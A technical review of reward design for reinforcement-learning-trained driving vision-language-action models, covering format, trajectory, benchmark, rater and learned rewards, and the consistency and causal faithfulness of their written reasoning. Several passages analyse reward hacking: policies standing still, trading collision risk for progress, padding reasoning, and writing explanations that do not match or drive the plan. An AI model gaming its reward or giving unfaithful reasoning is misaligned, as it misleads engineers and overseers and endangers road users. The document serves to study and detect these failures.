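Before a program can score a written answer, it has to find the plan in the text, a step called parsing. AutoVLA's parser only has to find the action tokens, which cannot be confused with ordinary words. When the plan consists of digits or words, developers usually require tags that mark where each part of the answer begins and ends. The model earns a format reward for using the required structure, whatever the content.

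Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, use an unusually elaborate template. Their model, VLA-World, generates an image of the road half a second ahead and reasons about it before planning. Its answer has six tagged parts:

- **perception**: nearby road users and the edges of the road
- **prediction**: the car's movement and direction over the next half second
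- **visual**: the tokens of the generated image
- **think**: the reasoning about that image
- **action**: the meta-action
- **answer**: the trajectory for the next three seconds

Another reward checks that the image has the right number of tokens and that each one is in the image codebook. Otherwise the program could not decode the image.

A Drive-R1 answer needs only two tagged parts, one for thinking and one for the trajectory. The first answer below is abridged from one that Li and colleagues print for a right turn at a junction. The second is an invented variant with the same plan in the wrong place. Drive-R1's trajectory reward is $2e^{-d}/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the distance from the human's trajectory. The scores assume that $d$ is the average distance over the six waypoints, here 0.97 metres, and that correct formatting earns 1.

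| | Well-formed answer | Malformed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Turning right; white sedan in the lane; move right and hold speed | The same text, then the six waypoints |
| Trajectory | (0.15, 2.54), (0.47, 4.99), … (2.30, 13.20) | Missing |
| Format reward | 1 | 0 |
| Trajectory reward | 0.55 | 0 |
| Total | 1.55 | 0 |

A person could read the same path in both answers, but the parser finds nothing to score in the second. The model can therefore lose more than the format reward when the parser cannot read its answer. AutoVLA has no separate format reward and gives output errors a driving score of zero. Alpamayo-R1 similarly sets its reward for agreement between reasoning and trajectory to zero if the program cannot recognise a driving decision in the text.

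### How a format reward can mislead

A format reward can outweigh the driving reward while many answers are still malformed. Suppose that, of four answers at the roadworks, two are malformed and score 0, one is well-formed but hits the barricades and scores 1, and one is well-formed and drives well, scoring 1.9. The average is 0.725, so the answer that hits the barricades gets a positive normalized advantage of 0.35, and training makes it more likely. SFT largely prevents this by teaching the structure before RL begins.

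Once the model has learned the template, the format reward affects training only when an answer breaks the format. If all four answers in a group earn the same format reward, it raises each answer's reward and the group's average by the same amount, so it cancels out of every advantage. Because the total reward includes the format reward, a rise early in training may show only that the model has learned where to put its tags.

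A model can also easily pass the format check without reasoning. The tags can be perfect even if the thinking section is empty or repeats "drive carefully" twenty times. Li and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for repetition. Adding it to the trajectory and format rewards lowered the average collision rate in their experiments from 0.18% to 0.14%. The whole difference came from the three-second mark, where the rate fell from 0.42% to 0.30%. That is about one of the 799 test scenes, too few to show that the penalty makes driving safer.

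Neither Drive-R1 nor VLA-World isolates the effect of the format reward. Drive-R1 always combines it with the trajectory reward, and VLA-World removes each of its four other rewards in turn but always keeps this one. The closest evidence is that removing VLA-World's check on image tokens raised the average distance from the human's path from 0.30 to 0.42 metres. But a faulty image also spoils the reasoning that depends on it, so this result is weak evidence for the value of tags. AutoVLA's gains show that RL can work without a separate format reward when SFT has already taught the structure.

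A fixed template can also require reasoning in scenes that don't need it. *AgentThink* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid templates add structure but reduce flexibility, though it also finds that open-ended reasoning can be shallow or redundant. When Li and colleagues used SFT to teach a model long reasoning for every scene, its average distance from the human's path was 0.56 metres. The distance was 0.45 metres for a model trained to give only the trajectory, and 0.41 metres for one trained on a mixture of the two kinds of answer. They suggest that habits learned from complex scenes add needless analysis, and therefore errors, in simple ones. They do not report results for simple and complex scenes separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

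AutoVLA has a template for each case. The short one states that no reasoning is needed and goes straight to the action tokens, while the long one introduces a structured analysis. During RL, a penalty on the length $L$ of the reasoning encourages the model to choose the short template when it can:

$$0.3\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.002\,(L-400)}}$$

If $L$ counts tokens, an answer with almost no reasoning loses about 0.09 and one with 700 tokens loses about 0.19. Long reasoning therefore has to raise the driving score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by about 0.10 to offset the difference.

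## What is the model rewarded for?

Once a program can find the plan in the model's answer, developers need a rule for scoring the driving. They have tried comparing the plan with the human driver's decision or path, applying a benchmark's scoring formula, using people's ratings, and training a network to predict the score. All of these rules score some bad driving highly.

### Matching the human's decision

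AlphaDrive plans in meta-actions, so its reward checks whether the model chose the same action as the human driver. Jiang and colleagues first gave credit only for an exact match. This made early training unstable, because a capital letter or an extra word could cost the model its reward. They then gave credit if the right action appeared anywhere in the answer, and the model sometimes learned to list every action. They settled on the F1 score,

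$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where precision $P$ is the share of the listed actions that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the right actions that the model listed. A model that lists all four speed actions (keep, accelerate, decelerate, stop) has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/4, so it scores 0.4.

The program grades speed and direction separately, each with the product

$$F_1\times w\times\big(1-\min(0.2,\,q)\big)$$

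The weight $w$ is larger for actions that matter more for safety, such as braking and steering. In the paper's example, "keep, straight" has a weight of 0.8 and "accelerate, left turn" has a weight of 1. The last factor rewards diversity using $q$, the share of the group's answers that made the same decision, so common decisions lose up to 20% of their reward. Jiang and colleagues added this factor because the answers tended to converge on a single decision late in training.

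The diversity factor encourages variety less than its name suggests. Because the factors multiply, an unusual action earns nothing unless it matches the human's. The deduction also reaches its maximum at $q=0.2$, so a decision shared by a fifth of the group loses as much as one shared by the whole group.

| Rewards used | Planning accuracy | F1 for "decelerate" | F1 for "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
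| Exact match | 42.36% | 47.48 | 62.70 |
| Exact match, format | 55.71% | 59.87 | 76.56 |
| F1, format | 67.91% | 61.38 | 85.75 |
| F1, format, safety weights | 72.20% | 67.60 | 86.76 |
| F1, format, diversity | 69.38% | 64.07 | 83.34 |
| All four | 77.12% | 71.40 | 86.63 |

The safety weights helped with braking, since "decelerate" gained 6.2 points while overall accuracy gained 4.3. Diversity alone added only 1.5 points to accuracy and made the model worse at stopping. Together the two added 9.2 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain why.

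RL also made better use of limited data. SFT followed by RL reached 70.83% accuracy with 50,000 training clips, while SFT alone reached only 65.40% with 110,000. With 20,000 clips, adding RL after SFT raised accuracy from 41.12% to 55.64%. Both the test and the reward measure agreement with the human's decision, so these results show that RL efficiently trains the model to match the human's decisions, but not that the car would have fewer accidents.

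A decision that matches the human driver's earns full reward even if the car then brakes too late. The driver's mistakes also count as correct answers. If the driver rolled past a stop sign, a model that outputs "stop" gets no reward for its speed decision.

### Staying close to the human's path

A model that outputs a trajectory can be graded on its distance from the human's. Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDrive-R²*, argue that distance alone is not enough, because a path can lie close to the human's and still demand steering or braking that no car can manage. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter VLM, to plan six waypoints over three seconds, and used GRPO with a score built from four kinds of error:

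$$\begin{aligned}C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[&\underbrace{(x_i-x_i^*)^2+(y_i-y_i^*)^2}_{\text{position}}+\underbrace{(\delta_i-\delta_i^*)^2}_{\text{steering}}+\underbrace{(v_i-v_i^*)^2}_{\text{speed}}\\&+\underbrace{(\delta_i-\delta_{i-1})^2+(v_i-v_{i-1})^2}_{\text{smoothness}}\Big]\end{aligned}$$

Here $\delta$ is the steering angle, $v$ is the speed, and an asterisk marks the human's value. The paper calls this sum a reward, but it grows as the plan gets worse. Training must therefore reverse its sign or convert it in some other way, but the published formula doesn't include this step.

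On nuScenes, the average distance from the human's path was 0.27 metres after SFT and 0.19 metres after RL with all four terms. Yuan and colleagues then left out one term at a time:

| Term left out of the RL reward | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 m |
| Steering | 0.21 m |
| Speed | 0.22 m |
| Smoothness | 0.24 m |
| Position | 0.53 m |

Without the position term in the reward, RL roughly doubled the error remaining after SFT. A plan with constant speed and steering gets a perfect smoothness score regardless of where the car ends up, so the other terms cannot replace the position term.

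Yuan and colleagues weighted the terms equally, and found that weights falling from 0.4 for position to 0.1 for smoothness gave a worse result, 0.22 metres. They conclude that all the terms are equally important, but equal weights do not give the terms equal influence, because the terms have different units. A position error of one metre adds 1 to the sum, while a steering error of 0.1 radians, about six degrees, adds 0.01.

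These ablations also measure only distance from the human's path. They suggest that the extra terms bring plans closer to that path, but they don't test whether the terms make plans drivable and comfortable, as intended. All of the finished model's plans passed the comfort check on NAVSIM, but so did those of TransFuser, an older planner trained by imitation.

Getting closer to the human's path also doesn't guarantee safety. The three-billion-parameter version of AutoDrive-R² averaged 0.49 metres from the human's path, with a collision rate of 0.48%. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without driving training, averaged 1.45 metres away but had a lower collision rate of 0.17%.

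The smoothness term can even favour a worse emergency stop. Suppose a road worker steps out 12.3 metres ahead, and the human driver brakes from 12 m/s at 6 m/s², stopping in 12 metres. A plan that copies this exactly gets a penalty of 6.0, all of it from the speed changes. A plan that brakes at 5.7 m/s² gets a better reward, with a penalty of about 5.8, but it needs another 0.6 metres to stop and would hit the worker.

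### A benchmark score as the reward

Another approach is to simulate what happens if the car follows the plan. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, introduced the PDMS for this purpose. The benchmark takes a plan for a recorded scene, moves the car along it for four seconds on a simplified map, and replays the other road users as they actually moved. The score for the scene is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

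- **NC, no at-fault collision**: 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise
- **DAC, drivable-area compliance**: 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it leaves it
- **EP, ego progress**: distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could safely cover
- **TTC, time to collision**: 0 if at any moment the car would soon hit another vehicle by keeping its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise
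- **C, comfort**: whether acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within set limits

A zero in either NC or DAC makes the whole score zero. The other three metrics form a weighted average. Dauner and colleagues took the weights from the rule-based planner and an earlier driving competition. When they tested equal weights instead, the top three entries in the first NAVSIM competition kept their places. This supports using the weights to rank finished planners, but a policy that trains on the score can adapt to whatever weights the developers choose.

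*FocusDrive* uses this score as its entire GRPO reward. Its two-billion-parameter model can point to the part of the image that matters most before it writes its plan. RL raised the model's PDMS from 88.9 to 91.1. A comparison model that reasoned only in text gained slightly more, going from 87.6 to 90.2, so the benefit of this reward does not depend on pointing at the image.

### Three drives and their scores

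The table applies the formula to three invented drives. The last column shows what they would score if the five components were simply averaged.

| Drive | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down and passes the roadworks | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Covers the same distance but hits a cyclist | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Stands still on a clear road | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

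When component scores are added, good results on some can make up for a failure on another. The drive that hits the cyclist still scores 0.58 for staying on the road, making progress and accelerating smoothly. If the collision score instead multiplies the rest, a collision score of zero makes the total zero, however well the drive does on the other components.

A car that stands still passes every check except progress, so it keeps 7/12 of the score. In some scenes it loses even less, because NAVSIM doesn't penalise low progress if the rule-based planner could safely cover less than five metres. This is sensible for a car waiting in a queue. On a clear road, good driving scores much higher than standing still, but standing still can be above average for its group. If, in a group of four plans, two hit a cyclist, one stands still and one drives well, the scores are 0, 0, 0.58 and 0.96. The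 average is 0.39, so training makes standing still more likely. A policy that rarely finds a good plan in difficult scenes could therefore learn to wait.

Our barricades are static objects, so hitting one only halves the score. A plan that hits one but otherwise matches the first drive could still score 0.48. A plan that causes a collision with a person or a vehicle scores zero at any speed, so braking late to soften the impact doesn't raise its score.

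Even with the gates, a policy can trade safety for progress across many scenes. Suppose a car can pass a parked van slowly, with a progress score of 0.8, or quickly, with a progress score of 1. Without a collision, the slow pass earns 11/12 and the fast one earns 1. Occasionally a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, and only the slow car can stop in time. The fast pass still has the higher average reward if it hits someone less than once in 12 attempts. If the weight on progress were 2 instead of 5, that limit would be about once in 22. The weights therefore imply a tolerated collision rate, and in both cases it is one that nobody would choose as a safety standard.

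Human drivers score 94.8 on NAVSIM's test scenes, and nearly all the points they lose are for progress, where they score 87.5. A policy that drives as safely as they do can therefore noticeably exceed their total only by covering more ground.

Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also ignores traffic lights and stop signs, and doesn't penalize the car when another vehicle hits it from behind. The car can therefore get full marks after running a red light if the junction stays clear for four seconds, or after pulling out in front of a car that then fails to stop. Yang and colleagues add that fixed rules often miss how road users interact, such as whether a car gives way at the right time.

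NAVSIM's second version addresses part of this with the Extended PDMS (EPDMS). *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives it as

$$\begin{aligned}\text{EPDMS}={}&\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\\&\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}\end{aligned}$$

The new gates check that the car drives in the right direction (DDC) and obeys traffic lights (TLC). LK measures lane keeping, and HC and EC measure comfort. A plan is not penalized for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene. The score now penalizes running red lights, but it penalizes standing still less than before, because progress has a smaller share of the total weight. A car that stands still and passes every other check keeps 11/16 of the score, or 0.69.

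### Ratings from people

People can judge qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a driver left enough room or hesitated too long. The Rater Feedback Score on Waymo's data extends such judgements to new plans. If $s_j$ is the grade of the nearest rated trajectory and $d$ is the plan's distance from it, the score is roughly

$$\begin{cases}s_j & \text{if the plan stays close to the rated trajectory}\\ \max\big(4,\ s_j\,g(d)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

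where $g$ falls exponentially with distance.

*Poutine* (2025) used GRPO with these ratings to train a three-billion-parameter VLM. The score rose from 7.91 without RL to 7.99, enough for first place on Waymo's benchmark. Removing the automatically generated captions from the earlier training data had a larger effect, lowering the score from 8.12 to 7.94 in a separate comparison without RL. Ratings did produce larger gains with Lu and colleagues' method.

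*VL-DPO* (2026) first trained a trajectory model to copy only the highest-rated path in each scene. It then applied DPO to pairs of plans that a VLM had ranked, which raised the rater score by a further 4.07% and cut the distance from the human's path by 6.5%. This suggests that a model can learn more from comparing plans than from copying the best one. But because a VLM ranked the pairs, the result does not show how much additional human ratings would help.

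The rater score does not distinguish between plans that are far from every rated trajectory. Such a plan gets 4 out of 10 whether it stops for no reason or drives into the barricades, so the model cannot learn from the reward which is worse. The minimum can even give a worse plan a higher score. If raters gave a path 2 because it brushed a barricade, a plan that follows that path scores 2, while one that swerves much further into the roadworks could score 4.

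### A learned model of the score

Simulating every plan takes time and requires the positions of all other road users. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) avoids simulation during RL by training a network to predict the simulator's scores. The network takes camera images and a planned trajectory, and predicts eight of the nine EPDMS components. It omits EC, which requires two simulations per scene.

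A network trained only on good human driving would have little basis for recognising a bad plan. The researchers, most of them at Bosch, therefore collected a wide range of trajectories. They took unfinished plans from different stages of the driving model's generation process, grouped human trajectories into between 32 and 8,192 typical patterns, and placed the car at several starting positions in each scene. NAVSIM's simulator scored all the trajectories, and the network learned to reproduce the scores.

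The reward for RL is then a weighted sum,

$$\hat r=\sum_m w_m\,\hat r_m$$

where $\hat r_m$ is the predicted score for component $m$. EPDMS multiplies its collision and road scores into the total, but this reward adds them, so more progress can make up for more collisions.

After RL, the progress score on navhard, a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes, rose by 12.3 points, while the scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision all fell. The unweighted sum of these four scores rose by 8.9 points, but EPDMS, which applies the gates, rose by only 0.5. EC, the comfort measure that the reward omits, fell from 76.0 to 72.4.

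The additive formula is a likely cause, but the network's prediction errors could also have contributed. Jiang and colleagues at Bosch did not train a version that multiplied the predicted gates, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. Prediction errors are a risk even if they did not contribute here, because a plan that drives straight through barricades can get the maximum score if the network does not detect them in the image.

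### Do component scores and KL penalties prevent this?

Yang and colleagues warn that developers usually set reward weights by hand, and that a policy can raise its total reward by exploiting an easy component without driving better overall. Two common safeguards are publishing the component scores, which shows readers where a gain came from, and using a KL penalty or an imitation loss, which keeps the policy close to human driving. FocusDrive and IRL-VLA use both. The table shows their scores before and after RL.

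| Component | FocusDrive, PDMS | FocusDrive, EPDMS | IRL-VLA, EPDMS on navhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.7 → 99.3 | 98.7 → 99.3 | 98.3 → 96.9 |
| Stays on the road | 96.8 → 98.8 | 96.8 → 98.8 | 92.4 → 91.3 |
| Time to collision | 95.5 → 97.7 | 98.0 → 98.9 | 97.1 → 96.2 |
| Progress | 82.4 → 82.8 | 86.7 → 84.9 | 83.9 → 96.2 |
| Total | 88.9 → 91.1 | 89.1 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 74.9 |

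FocusDrive is good evidence that the safeguards work. RL could not improve its score on comfort, the easiest component, because that score was already 100. Its PDMS rose mainly because the car left the road less often and kept safer distances. On EPDMS, however, progress fell by 1.8 points while the total rose by 2.0, so the total alone does not show that the car became safer partly at the expense of progress.

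IRL-VLA is evidence against relying on a penalty. Its training included a KL term and also an imitation loss, whose weight the researchers varied:

| Weight of the imitation loss | No at-fault collision | Progress | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 98.3 | 83.9 | 74.4 |
| 1.0 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 73.9 |
| 0.5 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 74.9 |
| 0.1 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 73.4 |

Making the imitation loss ten times stronger hardly changed the trade-off between progress and collisions. Only the middle of the three settings beat the model before RL. The researchers report that setting as their main result on the same 136 scenes, so some of its half-point gain may come from choosing the best of three runs.

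Yuan and colleagues varied the KL penalty in AutoDrive-R². The distance from the human driver's path was 0.21 metres with a coefficient of 0.02, 0.19 metres with 0.04 and 0.20 metres with 0.06. A moderate penalty thus seems to help training slightly, but they did not report collisions or comfort for these runs, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty stops a policy from exploiting its reward.

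Component scores are more informative, though they too are averages. *PlanWAM* (2026) points out that NAVSIM calculates the total for each scene before averaging, so combining the published component scores may not give the published total. For FocusDrive after RL, putting the average components into the PDMS formula gives 90.1 instead of 91.1. The averages also don't show whether a policy gave up progress in scenes that required caution or in scenes where the road was clear.

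Two models with similar total scores can drive very differently. *FocusDrive* compares published results, in which the model that Chen and colleagues trained with RL has a PDMS of 90.3 and FocusDrive has 91.1. The model from Chen and colleagues has a higher progress score (88.5 against 82.8), but it leaves the road in 3.1% of scenes, compared with 1.2% for FocusDrive.

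## Does the car do what its reasoning says?

A reward based only on the plan gives a good trajectory the full score, whatever text the model wrote before it. A model can therefore write "stop for the pedestrian" and plan to drive on. It can also plan well but give a reason that isn't in the scene, such as slowing down at roadworks "for the red light" when there is no traffic light. Either fault misleads engineers who read the text to find out why a car braked, and makes safety checks of the text before the car moves unreliable.

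*Alpamayo-R1* describes failures of NVIDIA's own model after SFT. At a stop sign, the model's written plan was to stop and then accelerate, but its planned path stopped halfway and never moved off. In another scene, the written plan was to keep the lane behind a lead vehicle, but the path changed lanes. At a construction site, the model overlooked the barriers and described normal traffic.

### Explanations built around a decision

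NVIDIA's researchers attribute part of the problem to training data. They found that the written reasoning in existing driving datasets is often vague ("be cautious and watch out") or cites things that don't affect the decision, such as sunny weather. Some of it also refers to events later in the video, which teaches a model to base its reasons on events it cannot yet see. Their replacement, the Chain of Causation dataset, has 700,000 video segments.

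Each trace contains at most one decision about speed, from a closed list of seven, and one about direction, from a closed list of eight. The lists distinguish, for example, following a lead vehicle from yielding to someone with right of way, and a nudge within the lane from one that crosses the line. Any relevant cause is allowed if it is visible in the two seconds before the decision. Human labellers mark possible causes in those two seconds of video before they watch the next six. They then choose the decision the driver made and write a trace using the causes they marked. For our barricades, it might read "Nudge right within the lane because barricades block its left side."

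People labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest under similar restrictions. To check the labels, GPT-5 answered true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers agreed with human ones 92% of the time. In this check, the new traces scored more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form ones. GPT-5 was partly grading its own labels, though its agreement with people is reassuring.

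Labellers can see what the driver did and what was in view, but they have to infer why the driver did it. If a driver slowed down near barricades to read a street sign, the reasoning trace will probably still give the barricades as the reason.

### Three rewards on a small model

The researchers then applied RL to a model with 0.5 billion parameters that had already learned from these traces. For the reasoning reward, a large reasoning model compares the trained model's trace with the reference trace and the camera image, and grades it from 0 to 5. A trace with the right behaviour and fully consistent reasons gets 5. A trace with roughly the right behaviour but incomplete or slightly wrong reasons gets 3, and an unrelated or opposite trace gets 0. The grader does not see the planned trajectory.

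A separate program checks whether the trajectory matches the reasoning. It converts the trajectory into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer right", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and compares the two. The reward is 1 if both speed and direction match and 0 otherwise. A third reward penalises unsafe or physically implausible trajectories.

| Training | Distance from the human's path | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
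|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| SFT, then RL on reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| RL on reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| RL on reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the text but made the trajectory match it less well. The model probably learned to write down the human's decision more often, while nothing moved its trajectory toward that decision. Adding the consistency reward corrected this, and the distance from the human's path fell to 1.92 metres, although neither reward measures distance.

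Better agreement did not make the plans safer. Close encounters rose slightly, from 5.8% to 6.2%, when the researchers added the consistency reward, and fell to 3.7% only when they added the safety reward. The safety reward worsened the other measures very little, but about one plan in six still failed the consistency check.

All of these figures are open-loop. The reasoning grader and the consistency check were also used as rewards in training, so high scores in those two columns show that the model learned to score well on them, but its explanations may not have improved. The drop in distance is better evidence, because neither reward in that run measured distance. The car follows the action expert's path on the road, and that path would need its own consistency check.

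### Agreement as the only reward

NVIDIA did not test the consistency reward by itself, but Jiang and colleagues did in WorkDrive, using a model with eight billion parameters. A program calculates the average curvature of the planned path and assigns it one of the five steering labels. The answer scores 1 if this label matches the meta-action in the text, 0.5 if only the direction matches and the sharpness doesn't, and 0 if the direction differs or the answer is badly formatted.

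Agreement between the text and the planned path rose from 80.2% to 100% after RL. Before RL, the usual mismatch was a straight path with "steer left" or "steer right" in the text. The collision rate also fell, and the planned endpoint moved closer to the human's, from 38.35 to 35.87 pixels away. But the average error over the first ten of the path's 15 points rose slightly, from 3.52 to 3.64 pixels, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from the last five points.

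It is surprising that this works, because the reward doesn't depend on the human driver or on obstacles. A model gets the full reward if it announces "sharp steer left" and then steers sharply left into the barricades, or if it goes straight in every scene and says so. Jiang and colleagues argue that if the announced direction is right, a path that follows it will be better. SFT therefore has to make the announcement right most of the time. They used no KL penalty, so it was mainly the model's starting point and a short, gentle round of RL that kept it from drifting toward announcing bad maneuvers and carrying them out. The lower collision rate suggests that it didn't drift far.

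The check also ignores speed and everything in the text except the steering direction, so "a cyclist is ahead, steer right" passes even if there is no cyclist. Averaging the bend can also mislabel a path. A path that moves right around the barricades and then straightens up bends right and then left, and the two bends largely cancel in the average. The program may label such a path "go straight" and withhold the reward from a model that correctly announced "steer right".

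### What happens to the text when only the path counts

Oh (2025), in *LaViPlan*, ran nearly the opposite experiment on the same collection of roadworks scenes. The reward depended on the answer's format and on how close the path was to the human's, both on average and at the endpoint. The model had to write out its reasoning, but the content of that reasoning did not affect the reward.

The average path error fell by 12% in scenes with fairly straight paths and by 9% in scenes with more turning. Then Oh compared the model's scene descriptions with the reference descriptions, using a language model that judges whether one text follows from another.

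| Relation to the reference description | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from it | 44.8% | 37.7% |
| Neither follows nor conflicts | 25.3% | 29.1% |
| Contradicts it | 29.9% | 33.1% |

BERTScore, which measures similarity in wording, also fell, from 0.748 to 0.712. Oh points out that the new descriptions are shorter and concentrate on hazards such as cones, barriers and work vehicles, and argues that this makes them more useful for planning. The shorter length could well explain the lower BERTScore, but it explains the extra contradictions less well, because leaving out a pavement doesn't contradict a text that mentions one. Contradictions rose by only about three percentage points, and an automatic judge makes mistakes, so the rise is mild evidence that the descriptions became less accurate. The results are clearer evidence that the path can improve without the text getting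 closer to the reference.

### Rewarding what the model sees

A program can check claims about objects more easily than it can check an argument. AutoDrive-P³, by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses this to grade the steps before the plan. The model draws a box around each important object, predicts what the object will do, and then plans a path. The total reward is proportional to

$$R_{\text{format}}+2R_{\text{perception}}+2R_{\text{prediction}}+5R_{\text{plan}}$$

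The perception reward depends on how well the boxes overlap with the correct ones and on how many objects the model missed or made up. The prediction reward is the share of behaviours predicted correctly, weighted towards well-placed boxes and multiplied by the perception reward, so a model earns little for predicting the behaviour of an object it has put in the wrong place. The planning reward is 1 for the human's exact path and about 0.54 for a path one metre away.

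With these weights, an answer that lists only imaginary objects but gives a perfect path scores 6 out of 10. An answer with the right objects and behaviours but a path one metre off scores 7.7.

| Training | Perception score | Prediction score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.17% |
| SFT, then RL on the plan only | not given | not given | 0.12% |
| SFT, then RL on all three | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.06% |

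Perception and prediction scores roughly doubled, and collisions on recorded nuScenes scenes fell further than with a planning reward alone. The last two collision rates differ by six plans in 10,000, so the difference needs confirmation on harder scenes. The scores missing from the middle row would show whether rewarding only the plan makes the model's account of the scene worse. Ye and colleagues still combine the rewards into one score per answer, as in Alpamayo-R1. They acknowledge that their model still hallucinates in its reasoning.

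*OmniDrive-R1* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for looking at the right part of the image. While reasoning, the model can zoom in on a region and name what it expects to find there, such as a traffic light. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, compares the enlarged region with that name. The similarity becomes part of the reward, so no one has to draw boxes on the images by hand. Each further zoom earns less than the one before, to discourage the model from collecting rewards by zooming in on everything.

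On a set of driving questions, the same two-stage training gave 73.62% correct answers with this reward and 57.19% without it. Plain SFT reached 62.95%, so RL without the reward did worse than no RL. The questions were multiple-choice and didn't ask for trajectories, so the result doesn't directly measure driving. The reward also checks only that the region matches its name, so zooming in on a parked car and calling it "parked car" scores well even if the barricades are what matters.

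### Agreement is not causation

None of these rewards shows that the text produced the plan. The camera image can lead a model to write "keep right" and, separately, to plan a path to the right. The text and the plan would then agree, but deleting the text would not change the plan. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the decision and faithful if it reflects how the model reached that decision. They argue that agreement between text and action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can produce perfectly consistent traces while computing its action by another route.

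They looked for signs of this in NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. An annotator compared the reasoning of an SFT version and an RL version on 200 scenes, and the researchers recorded which version's planned path was closer to the human's. RL improved sideways accuracy most reliably where it had also improved the reasoning. But it often improved the path where the reasoning had stayed about the same, and sometimes where it had got worse. This pattern is consistent with planning that improved partly independently of the written reasoning, but it is only suggestive, because the comparison used one annotator and 200 scenes split into several groups.

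Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the trajectory is consistent with both. Using the critic as a reward in RL raised their faithfulness score by 4% over a leading alignment method and by 18% over training on trajectory error. All four checks still test only for agreement. A more telling result is that the trained model was 1.6 times as responsive as a state-of-the-art policy in scenes artificially edited to include rare events.

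### Cutting the reasoning short

Testing for causation requires changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this with language models in April 2026. They cut a reasoning trace of $T$ tokens after each token $k$, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning, is

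$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(p_k,\ p_T\big)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the full trace gives the answer a probability of 0.9. If the probability was already 0.9 after the first word, CIR is 0, and the model had in effect decided before it started to reason. If it stayed at 0.1 for three quarters of the trace and then jumped to 0.9, CIR is about 0.28 (with natural logarithms).

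Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with RL on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also trained models to answer without reasoning. These models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on puzzles where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, and 18 points less accurate on the others. So the model doesn't seem to have needed the reasoning that scored low.

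On eight puzzles where CIR was near zero, it rose to about 0.4 when SFT on just 64 worked solutions preceded RL, compared with about 0.05 without SFT. Adding CIR to the reward also raised it, without reducing accuracy.

Driving models usually go through SFT on thousands of traces, but this may not make their decisions depend on their reasoning. Most of these traces justify a decision that the labeller already knew, whereas the solutions in the puzzle experiment worked through the steps that lead to an answer. A driving model can also often choose a manoeuvre directly from the image, while some puzzles are very hard to solve without intermediate results.

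### Rewriting the reasoning of driving models

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, proposes the criterion that removing a critical object from the trace should change the trajectory predictably. Researchers have since begun to run such tests.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* tests AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and ORION, another driving VLA. The researchers keep the images fixed, edit the model's own text, and let the model plan from the edited version. Applied to "Nudge right because barricades block the left side", their edits would look like this:

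- **rewrite**: "Nudge left because barricades block the right side"
- **negation**: "The path ahead is clear, so there is no need to nudge"
- **swap**: a decision from another scene, such as "Slow down for the speed bumps"
- **filler**: meaningless dots of the same length
- **deletion**: no text at all

A model may react to any change of wording, so the researchers also have it plan from a paraphrase with the same meaning. They then subtract the effect of the paraphrase:

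$$\Delta=d(\text{edited text})-d(\text{paraphrase})$$

where $d$ is how far the trajectory moves from the one the model planned with its original text. For scale, they measure how far it moves when they blank out the cameras.

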